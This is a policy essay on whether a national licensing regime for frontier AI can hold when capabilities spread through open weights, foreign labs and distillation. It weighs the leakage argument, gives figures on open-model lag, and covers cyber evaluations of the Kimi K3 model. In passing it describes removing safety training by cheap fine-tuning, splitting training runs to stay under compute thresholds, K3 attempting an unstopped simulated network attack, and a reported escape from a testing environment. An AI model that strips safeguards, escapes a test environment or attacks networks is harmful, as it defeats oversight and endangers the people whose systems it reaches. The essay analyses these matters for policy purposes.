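# Can a National Licensing Regime for Frontier AI Hold When Models Spread Through Open Weights and Foreign Developers?

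## Permission, disclosure and the ways AI capabilities spread

A licensing regime for frontier AI legally requires companies to get a government's permission before they train or release a frontier model. Frontier models are general-purpose systems at or near the limit of what anyone can build, such as the most capable language models behind chatbots and software agents. The licence is a permit like those that states already require of airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. It is different from a software licence, which lets others use a company's code.

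The idea of licensing powerful AI models entered mainstream politics in 2023, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publicly argued for it. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts how opinion then turned against the idea. The US federal government opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, and the lawmakers who still wanted rules converged on making developers write and publish safety frameworks. The idea of requiring permission returned to the debate in April 2026, after Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented skill at cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a marked change afterwards, above all in what Trump administration officials said and did. By December 2026, the MONITOR Act was before the US Senate. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and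 Ford, 2026) calls it "a full-on licensing regime".

Any such law can bind only the developers, cloud companies and users within the government's reach, meaning those it can in practice compel. A trained model is a file that can be copied and sent abroad, so someone whom a licensed American company turns away may find a comparable model on a public website or on a server in Hangzhou. This availability of a capability from sources outside a rule's reach is called leakage.

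### Gates on release and gates on training

An approval gate is a rule that forbids a developer from training or releasing a model until a public authority has approved it. The developer must apply and submit evidence. Training or releasing the model without approval is an offence, even if no one is harmed.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) gave the fullest early statement of the proposal in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper with 24 authors from universities, think tanks and companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. (Not every author endorsed every claim.) They distinguish a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one, and are more confident that the release licence is needed.

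The proposed release licence resembles drug approval. To get and keep it, a developer must show that it meets a set of safety standards. These require it to test the model for dangerous capabilities and for how reliably it does what users intend, let outside experts probe it, and keep monitoring for new risks after release. The conditions of release can vary with the assessed risk. In the proposal's example, a model with no assessed severe risk is released without special restrictions. If the tests leave real uncertainty, the developer limits who may receive the model and monitors it for perhaps twelve months. A model with some dangerous uses and some safe ones is released with guardrails such as identity checks on customers. If a severe risk remains that nobody can confidently mitigate, the developer withholds the model, guards it against theft and considers deleting it.

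The authority might also license training, requiring proof of good security, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before a training run begins. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons to control training as well as release. Thieves can steal a model, or insiders can leak it, before it is released. Developers also use models internally and try them out on paid testers long before the public sees them, which blurs the line between development and release. And a company may never release a model, but sell the inventions it produces with it. American law has a few precedents for control at this stage. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

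A model can leak before its developer releases it to the public. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that it meant to share only with researchers who applied. Within a week people had posted it on several websites, against Meta's terms. An authority that waited for a general release would have been too late to decide whether the public should have the model.

The white paper reserves licensing for the riskiest activities, where other rules look inadequate, and suggests that licensing the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. An approval system also needs competent staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the system in a later American blueprint can constrain developers only as far as CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models, has the capacity to run it. An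 understaffed office either delays every model or approves them without proper review.

### Duties to disclose

A disclosure duty lets the developer proceed but requires it to publish specified facts or report them to a regulator. Some disclosures are due before or at release, such as a risk assessment or a description of safety tests. Others are due when something goes wrong, such as an accident above a set level of severity. California's SB 53 is the best-known American law of this kind. An older model from company law is the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which requires firms with publicly traded shares to disclose specified financial information in annual and quarterly reports.

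A developer that refuses to report commits an offence, but its model normally stays on the market. The regulator can name the company publicly and fine it. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve exclusion from the market for flagrant cases, such as a company that repeatedly releases models that help criminals and ignores explicit instructions to stop. The regulator takes all of these steps after the fact, whereas a requirement to get permission stops the developer beforehand.

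Published reports let customers, journalists and rival laboratories check a company's claims, but a full account of how a model could help someone make a weapon would itself be dangerous, so some of the information has to go to officials in confidence. The 2023 paper presents disclosure as groundwork for licensing, because regulators could begin collecting information at once and would need it to judge whether licensing was warranted and what to ask of applicants. A legislature could combine the two by letting developers release a model once they file a report, while keeping a power to halt a dangerous one.

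### Hosted models and open weights

How much of a model's use either kind of rule can cover depends on how the developer distributes the model. What a model learns in training is stored in its weights, billions of numbers that a computer adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it again.

Users reach a hosted model only through the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and the weights stay on those servers. According to Toh and Jain's *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the developer can monitor use, cap its rate, detect unusual activity, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user, and withdraw the model altogether. Withdrawal can be quick. Anthropic shut off two models for all customers on 12 June 2026 after a US export control directive, as recorded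 in Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer has published for download. "Open source" is a stricter term. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that it traditionally implies the code and data are also public, so that others could rebuild the system, and that many supposedly open models fall short of this. The weights matter most for regulation because they are enough to run and change the model. Once a copy is downloaded, the developer loses all the powers on Toh and Jain's list over that copy. It cannot see who uses the copy, repair it or recall it. Terms of use do not restore this control. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work that Meta's terms forbade.

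The holder of a copy can also remove its safeguards, usually by fine-tuning it, which means briefly training it further on chosen examples. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, one of Meta's larger models of 2023, with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers did something similar to a hosted model through its owner's fine-tuning service, but the owner of a hosted model can notice and close the account. This complicates a release gate, because the authority examines one particular model, and the altered versions that appear a week later may behave quite differently. The intermediate outcomes in the 2023 scheme, such as customer checks and a year of monitoring, also depend on the developer still holding the only copy.

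*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. Many other people use open models through cloud companies, which regulators can contact. A draft statute by the American policy writer Dean W. Ball reflects this distinction by listing "open-weights release" and "hosted inference" as separate modes of distribution. It also counts anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified model, so legal duties could pass to whoever modified it.

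Weights that nobody can recall weaken a regulator's control, but some governments have good reason to want them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) advises countries that depend on foreign AI to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, in case a supplier's government cuts off a hosted model.

### Why laws count arithmetic

A rule that requires permission to train a model needs a test that works before the model exists. Nobody can examine the model's capabilities at that point, but its developer knows roughly how much computing it has budgeted for. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and a compute threshold is the number of operations above which a rule applies. American proposals repeatedly use a threshold of 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

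Anderljung and colleagues offered that number as an illustration. They estimated that a training run of that size would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, so the threshold would exclude universities and small firms, and any developer above it could afford to comply. The threshold is also simple and objective, and compute correlated with capability in earlier models. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used 10^26 for its reporting rules until President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, a tenth as much. Crossing either threshold triggered duties to assess or report, but did not require a developer to get permission.

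However, a fixed computing threshold becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. If they halve the computing that a given capability requires, a model that once took 10^26 operations takes 5 × 10^25, and the rule no longer covers its developer even though the product is just as dangerous. The 2023 paper suggested lowering the threshold over time by a formula. It also noted that developers could stay below the threshold by splitting the work. If one developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and another adds 2 × 10^25 of further training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold, although neither developer used that much. One remedy would be to put minimal conditions on publishing models that fall one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

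These repairs depend on an explicit assumption that highly capable models will continue to need resources only a few organisations have. If millions of people could build such a model, according to the paper, it might make more sense to regulate use and strengthen society's defences.

### Three routes around a gate

AI capabilities spread most directly through published weights. OpenAI, an American company that the US government can regulate, has released open-weight models, its first since 2019 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A new US licensing requirement could stop the next such release, but copies already downloaded abroad would keep working.

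The second route is development abroad. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built its R1 model without asking any American authority for permission, and R1 performed comparably to leading closed models. DeepSeek also published the weights, so R1 spreads by both routes. But a foreign developer that kept its weights private could still sell access from its own servers.

Such a developer can build on a stronger model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In March 2023 researchers at Stanford University used sample answers from an OpenAI model to fine-tune Meta's LLaMA into Alpaca, a rough imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600. That figure excludes the expensive training Meta had already done, and later research suggested that this kind of imitation falls short of the original's capabilities. American legislators still take the method seriously. In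 July 2026 the Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) announced a bipartisan bill to help laboratories share information about "distillation attacks from foreign adversaries". Distillation makes hosting less of a barrier than it appears, because other developers can reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities from its answers without access to its weights.

The remaining route is for developers to move abroad. Hypothetically, a San Francisco laboratory that objected to needing a license for training might set up an overseas subsidiary and train its next model there. Anderljung and colleagues list "regulatory flight" among their uncertainties but name no company that had fled. In response, they suggest regulating which models people in a country may use, since customers will seldom move abroad to get a different model and companies want to sell to them where they live.

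Advocates of licensing knew from the start that AI capabilities spread, and they counted this as a reason to regulate. OpenFold, a public counterpart to DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold 2, followed the original by about two years. DeepMind's language model Gopher, which outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3 on many tests, came about seven months after GPT-3 was announced. The advocates caution that such cases are not necessarily typical, but they conclude that if a dangerous capability will soon be everywhere, it should be examined before its first release. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also starts from the ease of copying, but it argues that restricting open models, on its own, pushes the danger into places that are harder to see and govern. It likens weights to encryption software rather than to the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

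Under the 2023 proposal, a model's capabilities should count as dangerous only if access to them significantly raises the risk of harm above what it would be without that model. By this standard, the case for refusing a licence largely disappears if the applicant's foreign rivals have already published something equally capable, but it survives if the nearest alternative is much weaker or a year away.

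One question is whether a national licensing requirement still reduces risk when comparable models exist beyond its reach. Another is whether a disclosure duty loses less of its value than a licensing requirement does as the share of relevant models under the rule shrinks. One reason to think so is that refusing a licence protects people only while the capability is hard to get elsewhere, whereas an honest risk assessment of one model stays true of that model however many others escape the rule. But a disclosure duty does not by itself block any model, so it offers less protection to begin with, and a regulator with thorough reports from five cooperative laboratories may still know nothing about a sixth.

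## The argument that leakage defeats licensing, premise by premise

People who say that licensing would not work may mean that it would fail at any one of three goals. Licensing could control a developer's conduct, so that the company trains and releases only what the authority allows. It could limit what is publicly available, so that someone who wants a model that can break into computer networks cannot get one anywhere. Or it could reduce harm, so that criminals break into fewer networks. A government can fully achieve the first goal without making any progress on the other two.

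In June 2026, Anthropic shut down its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in response to an export control directive. The directive covered only foreign nationals, including some of Anthropic's own staff, but the company said it could comply in time only by disabling the models for everyone, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. The White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing ten days earlier, but *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) calls the result "a licensing system in disguise". Anthropic negotiated in private and brought Fable back weeks later with tighter guardrails.

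So the government did control Anthropic's conduct. It had no such control over Moonshot, the Chinese company that released the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes how that release brought a year of unresolved policy arguments to a head. The effect on harm is harder to know, because it depends on who would have used Fable 5 for an attack in those weeks and whether they gave up, waited or used something else.

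Radio licensing has the same gap. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the American airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he recalls shutting down a pirate station that consisted of a laptop and an off-the-shelf transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. The licences bound the licensees, but anyone with cheap equipment could still broadcast. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" for the same reason. If anything, pirate AI would be harder to find. The FCC locates pirate stations by driving around with equipment that traces their transmissions, but a model running on a private server gives off no such signal.

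### The argument and the people who make it

The argument from leakage runs as follows:

1. Comparable capability will soon exist outside the gate.
2. The state cannot reach those sources.
3. People who would do harm will use them.
4. So the gate prevents little harm.
5. The gate still burdens those who obey it.
6. So governments should not adopt it.

Most of this argument comes from two computer scientists at Princeton, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who have revised their position over three years. Their *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) starts from the falling cost of training. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a given standard fell by a factor of 44, halving about every 15 months. They also pointed to Falcon, one of the most capable open language models of the time. Its developers trained it on 384 graphics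 processors for 60 days, or about 553,000 processor-hours. At $1.44 per processor-hour, the lowest rate Kapoor and Narayanan quote, that comes to roughly $800,000.

For premise 2, they argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing rule. A government could make data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power, but as training got cheaper, the government would have to watch more and more people, and it would need other countries to do the same. They allowed that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but said this would "at most, buy a few years of time", until too many organisations could afford to build such a model.

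The rest of the essay dealt with premise 5. Kapoor and Narayanan expected licensing to leave only a handful of companies able to build the best models. Thousands of applications would then share the same security flaws, and a job applicant rejected by one employer's software might be rejected everywhere. Those few companies would also decide what chatbots may say and gain more influence over the rules. Others also argued that licensing would be both futile and harmful. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, predicted that strict licensing would be "ineffective or counterproductive" and would concentrate power. Wheeler had seen spectrum licences shift from protecting the public to protecting the businesses that held them.

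The 2023 essay says little about premise 3. It takes for granted that people with bad intentions would train or find another model.

Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They now put the gap between the best models and what the public can get at a few months, down from the few years they had once allowed. They also give premise 3 some support by arguing that companies adopt new technology slowly, while an attacker can use a new model without reorganising anything. Their complaint about the burden is now that release restrictions fall on the companies that make tools rather than on the people who do the harm. They warn of escalation too, because a government serious about keeping a capability scarce would have to restrict open weights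 and even paid access to hosted models.

They had, however, become less dismissive of holding models back. They thought that voluntary testing before release could, if done well, give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access "might be helpful in the short run". But they preferred resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, which they had already proposed in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Resilience measures include paying people who find security flaws, using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA, all of which help whichever model an attacker uses.

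The latest version of the argument is Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which announces a new research organisation. They call advanced AI transformative, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and grant that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They still accept premise 1 in full, since they expect highly capable models to be widely available, and they want resilience to become central for that reason.

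### Partial prevention

The step from the first three premises to the fourth is weaker than it looks. Suppose that a gate withholds a model, that a share *s* of would-be attackers switch to an ungated one, and that the substitute lets them do a fraction *e* of the harm they would have done with the original. The gate then prevents a share of the harm equal to

1 − (*s* × *e*).

If every attacker switches to an equally good model, licensing prevents nothing. If eight in ten switch and the substitute is 70% as useful to them, licensing still prevents 1 − (0.8 × 0.7), or 44%, of the harm it would prevent if there were no substitute. These figures are invented, but they show that leakage defeats licensing only if nearly all attackers switch and the substitute is nearly as good.

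Even a small percentage reduction in risk may be worth having if the harm is large enough, just as locks are useful even though some burglars can pick them. But a lock still lets the householder in, while restricting access to a general-purpose model also shuts out people who would use it for defence.

That could make the true figure worse than the formula's result. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks. Fuzzers have long found flaws at a scale no human can match, and anyone can download them. They became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do. If a gate takes an equivalent AI model away from law-abiding security teams while attackers switch to a foreign one, harm could go up. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* makes this complaint about the June order.

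So an authority that wants premise 4 to be false has to consider who keeps access. A licensing rule that lets hospitals and software companies use a model months before the public would do more to make the premise false than one that shuts everyone out.

### What a delay is worth

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate a delay of a few months, which can support either side. That is too short if the aim is to keep a capability scarce permanently, but it may be enough if someone uses the time to prepare defenses. An article on the legal and security site Lawfare suggests that defenders might have needed only a few weeks' lead against the cyber risks of Mythos. A delay of the same length would give much less protection against biological risks, because developing vaccines and stockpiling equipment take far longer. The actual length of the delay, and how it varies by capability, need to be measured.

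The argument also depends on which models the licensing rule covers. The 2023 essay is about a fixed level of capability, which gets cheaper to reach every year until policing it is hopeless. A rule that always covers the newest models does not become unenforceable in this way. If rivals trail by six months, the authority can give defenders a six-month start on each new generation of models. Restricting access might even lengthen the gap a little, since nobody can distil a model without access to its outputs.

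A delay helps only if a country uses it to strengthen its defences. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that a country which relies on models being scarce will neglect those defences, and that a single breakthrough that made training cheaper would then do more damage. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) raises the related worry that gated releases divert money and political attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

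The warning is fair, but it also counts against their alternative. They admit that resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. If the defences are going to be late anyway, a few extra months to prepare are worth more. And a legislature can both pay for better hospital security and run a licensing regime, unless one crowds out the other.

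### Can a rule be both unenforceable and stifling?

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the 2023 essay within days in *AI #16* (2023). He noticed that critics tend to claim both that nobody could enforce licensing and that it would stifle competition. He thought it very hard for both to be true, since the rule either stops people from building models or doesn't. He allowed one exception, a rule that harms other developers' efforts "but not enough".

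When enforcement is uneven, that exception applies to many cases. An American start-up with a bank account and an office will obey a licensing law to stay out of court, but a laboratory in Hangzhou does not have to, and a criminal group will not. Both claims are therefore true of different groups, because the rule stifles the start-up and does not restrain the others. A reader's comment on Mowshowitz's post compares this to opiates in the United States. Legal barriers reduced the number of people who obtained opiates legally, and probably total use as well, but they pushed many of the remaining users to illegal sellers.

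Mowshowitz's objection still weakens part of the critics' case. Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest warnings about concentration describe a world in which only a few companies can build the best models and everyone depends on them. That could happen only if licensing worked fairly well. If excellent models keep arriving from outside the regime, users have other suppliers, and the monoculture that the essay warns of does not form. The critics can consistently argue that an unenforceable regime burdens domestic firms, but they cannot also blame it for the full harm of a worldwide oligopoly.

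The size of the burden also depends on how the government administers approval. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that the White House intervened over the deployment of Mythos without a statute authorizing it to do so or a published threshold. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, but he thinks this informal version may be worse, because a formal process would at least require the government to give public reasons and allow appeals.

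### Harm that starts inside the laboratory

Mowshowitz also complained that the talk of concentration and security flaws did not engage with the logic of extinction risk. People who worry about extinction are often thinking of a developer that loses control of its own system. Premise 3 has no bearing on that danger, which comes from the laboratory's own training and testing rather than from a criminal's choice between a gated model and a free one.

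Partial coverage is more useful against accidents than against deliberate misuse. An attacker can go to whichever supplier is easiest, so one model without controls may defeat the controls on several others. Accident risk does not shift between suppliers in this way. If a training licence makes an accident less likely at three laboratories, the total risk falls, even if two others carry on as before. This reply is weaker if the two others catch up and run the same risks with less care, or if the licence slows the careful laboratories and lets the careless ones lead. Whether requiring disclosure would work as well as requiring permission is a separate question.

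### "An FDA for AI"

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Carson Ezell raise the most careful doubts about licensing, though they think it might one day work. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they examine what drug approval depends on and whether those conditions exist for AI. They define approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto.

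In their account, the veto and the tests strengthen each other. A drug company runs more trials than it would choose to because the FDA's bar for launching a product is higher than its own. It also has reason to behave well, since its future profits depend on drugs the agency has yet to approve. This bears on premise 4 because some of a gate's benefit comes from the tests a developer runs to pass it. Those tests can expose faults in the developer's own model whatever a foreign rival has published, so a gate that binds only conduct may still achieve something.

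Carpenter and Ezell find that AI lacks much of what makes drug approval work. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but users can alter a model. A drug that fails its trials does no harm if it is never sold, but thieves can steal a model before its release. Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for, such as liver damage, and have the statistics to measure it, while AI testers mostly look for dangers that somebody has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this testing to the financial stress tests before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

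Supervision also requires staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even the FDA struggles to get the follow-up studies it asks for. Five years after it approved a group of new drugs in 2008, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to run such studies.

Carpenter and Ezell's worry about enforcement is the closest to the leakage argument. An unapproved medicine is hard to sell in quantity, partly because insurers will not pay for it, but AI has no equivalent check. Organisations in loosely regulated countries may build their own models, and because the risks could spread across borders, Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules matter far more for AI than for drugs. They see one advantage for regulators, which is that the largest training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying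 it may notice. They also suggest that approval regulation may work best in an industry with few firms. This is a difficulty for both sides of the licensing debate, because the concentration that Kapoor and Narayanan count as a drawback of licensing may be one of the conditions for enforcing it.

However, they name two main obstacles, and enforcement problems such as leakage are perhaps the less important one. The other is that nobody has well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. Even an authority with perfect control over every developer in the world would have to know which models to refuse.

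Carpenter and Ezell say that none of this is "an impossibility result". The FDA gained its power over new drugs in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them once they were on sale, review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies had to prove that their drugs worked only after 1962. European countries moved towards the American model, although their rules had long been laxer and drug companies might have been expected to drag American standards down. If AI regulation followed that path, some sources of models outside one country's licensing regime would become subject to licensing in their own countries.

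That took decades, though, and Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning by experience is a poor plan if the worst harm comes early. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more hopeful. It urges governments to seriously consider approval regulation for frontier AI and lists preparations that should come first, some of them urgent if the system is to be working within a few years.

### Which premises are empirical

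Evidence can support or undermine premises 1, 2, 3 and 5. Premise 4 is an inference from the first three, but evidence can test it too once someone specifies how much harm counts as "little".

Whether Premise 1 is true could change from one year to the next. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese companies have kept publishing strong models since DeepSeek's success in January 2025, and that these now undercut OpenAI and Anthropic on price. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for "security and controllability". By October, Fedasiuk was predicting in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable.

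Premise 2 depends on whom a government tries to reach. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce those risks, but only at the right chokepoints. Premise 3 is the hardest to check, because attackers seldom disclose which model they used or what they would have done without it.

Premise 6 is a judgement about what governments ought to do. Two people could agree on every measurement and still disagree about it if one cares more about a few months' protection and the other about the freedom of companies that have harmed nobody.

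## How much time a gate buys before others catch up

Premise 1 of the leakage argument is that comparable capability will soon exist outside the gate. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its appearance in a model the gate does not cover. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail closed ones, because anyone can download open-weight models. Their estimates for 2026 range from about two months to about eight, and much of the spread comes from differences in method.

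### How researchers measure the lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to match scores. An analyst takes a new open-weight model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks, and finds the day a closed model first did as well. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337 on the index, on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier.

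The lag then grows daily until someone publishes a better open model. Nobody had published one by 3 December, when the lag stood at 93 days. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, avoids this by averaging over time. It combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took that day's best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark data. They counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag between the two dates averaged four months. A stricter test, which required the open model's central estimate to be higher, gave an average of six months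 on the same data.

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, runs the benchmarks itself and uses a statistical method from school examinations called item response theory. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − θ)).

A model solves a task half the time when its capability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It reports capability on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by about ten.

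In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. V4 Pro scored 800 points, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released that month, scored 1260. The 460-point difference means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro would solve a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 would solve it nearly four times in five.

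### Why the estimates disagree

Several groups measured GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matches GLM-5.2's score on another Artificial Analysis index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers general ability and cyber skills separately, and quotes Z.ai's own claim about coding. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests cyber skills in two ways.

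| Source of the estimate | Ability tested | Closed model at a similar level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's claim, quoted by CAISI | Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| yaroslavvb | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI | General ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
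| AISI | Long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The choice of benchmarks explains a lot of this. Developers report the tests on which their models look good. V4 Pro was about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected, but eight months behind on CAISI's, which CAISI had committed to before seeing any results.

The measured lag also depends on whether the test questions are public. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro got 97% and GPT-5.5 got 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, deliberately or not, and many public tests have become too easy to separate good models from very good ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on the public ones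 and 8–10 months on the private ones. Epoch AI accepts that its own estimate may be too low for this reason.

Most estimates measure the lag from the date a closed model goes on sale. Laboratories have working models before then, and sometimes withhold the best ones, as Anthropic did with Mythos. The lag behind the best model in existence is therefore longer than the lag behind the best one on sale. An authority that licensed training would care about the longer lag, while one that licensed release would care more about the shorter one.

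The private tests are probably the better guide to a model's general ability on unfamiliar work, which favours the estimates of six to eight months. But those estimates date from the first half of 2026, before Moonshot's two strongest releases.

### Kimi K3

*China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reports that until July 2026, American AI leaders and policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. On 16 July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by the 27th. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that this is nearly twice the size of DeepSeek V4.

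K3's first scores were very good. It beat the best American models on sale, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that visitors see). Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it third for general ability, behind those two and about level with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by scaling01's count.

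Commentators disagreed widely about how far Kimi K3 was behind U.S. models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, declared that China had caught up, a view Flanders-China reported under the headline *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought the model probably did better on benchmarks than in practical use and put it at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. Mowshowitz added that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now", meaning that the same delay covers more progress when models improve faster.

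On 23 July, four days before K3's weights were due, the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It reports two main tests. In the first, the model had to exploit 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The worst outcome of such a flaw is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The best American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 achieved it on none.

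The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. It got to step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. But K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, so the testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it a way in.

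Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as promised. They take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*) and fit on an ordinary hard drive, although running the model takes far more expensive equipment. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that Moonshot also released a detailed technical report and three of the tools it used for training. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Department that K3 had escaped from a testing environment.

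By Raschka's method, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 95 days earlier, on 23 April. So if an American authority had blocked that release, people could have downloaded a model with a similar general score about three months later. This assumes that Moonshot would have made the same progress without GPT-5.5 on the market, which may not be true.

K3.1 Pro cut the lag at release to 64 days in November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out on 1 December and was 175 days behind. An American gate could have blocked Ergo without changing the overall lag, because a better Chinese model was already available. If Chinese developers had not published their models, the lag on Raschka's measure would have been about six months instead of three.

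### Dangerous capabilities can have a different lag

A licensing authority would hold back a model because of specific dangers, such as its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a general capability score may be a poor measure of those dangers.

The cyber lag shortened between 2025 and mid-2026. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. It later found a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and also tested it on simulated networks. AISI trusts the network results less because it has only a few.

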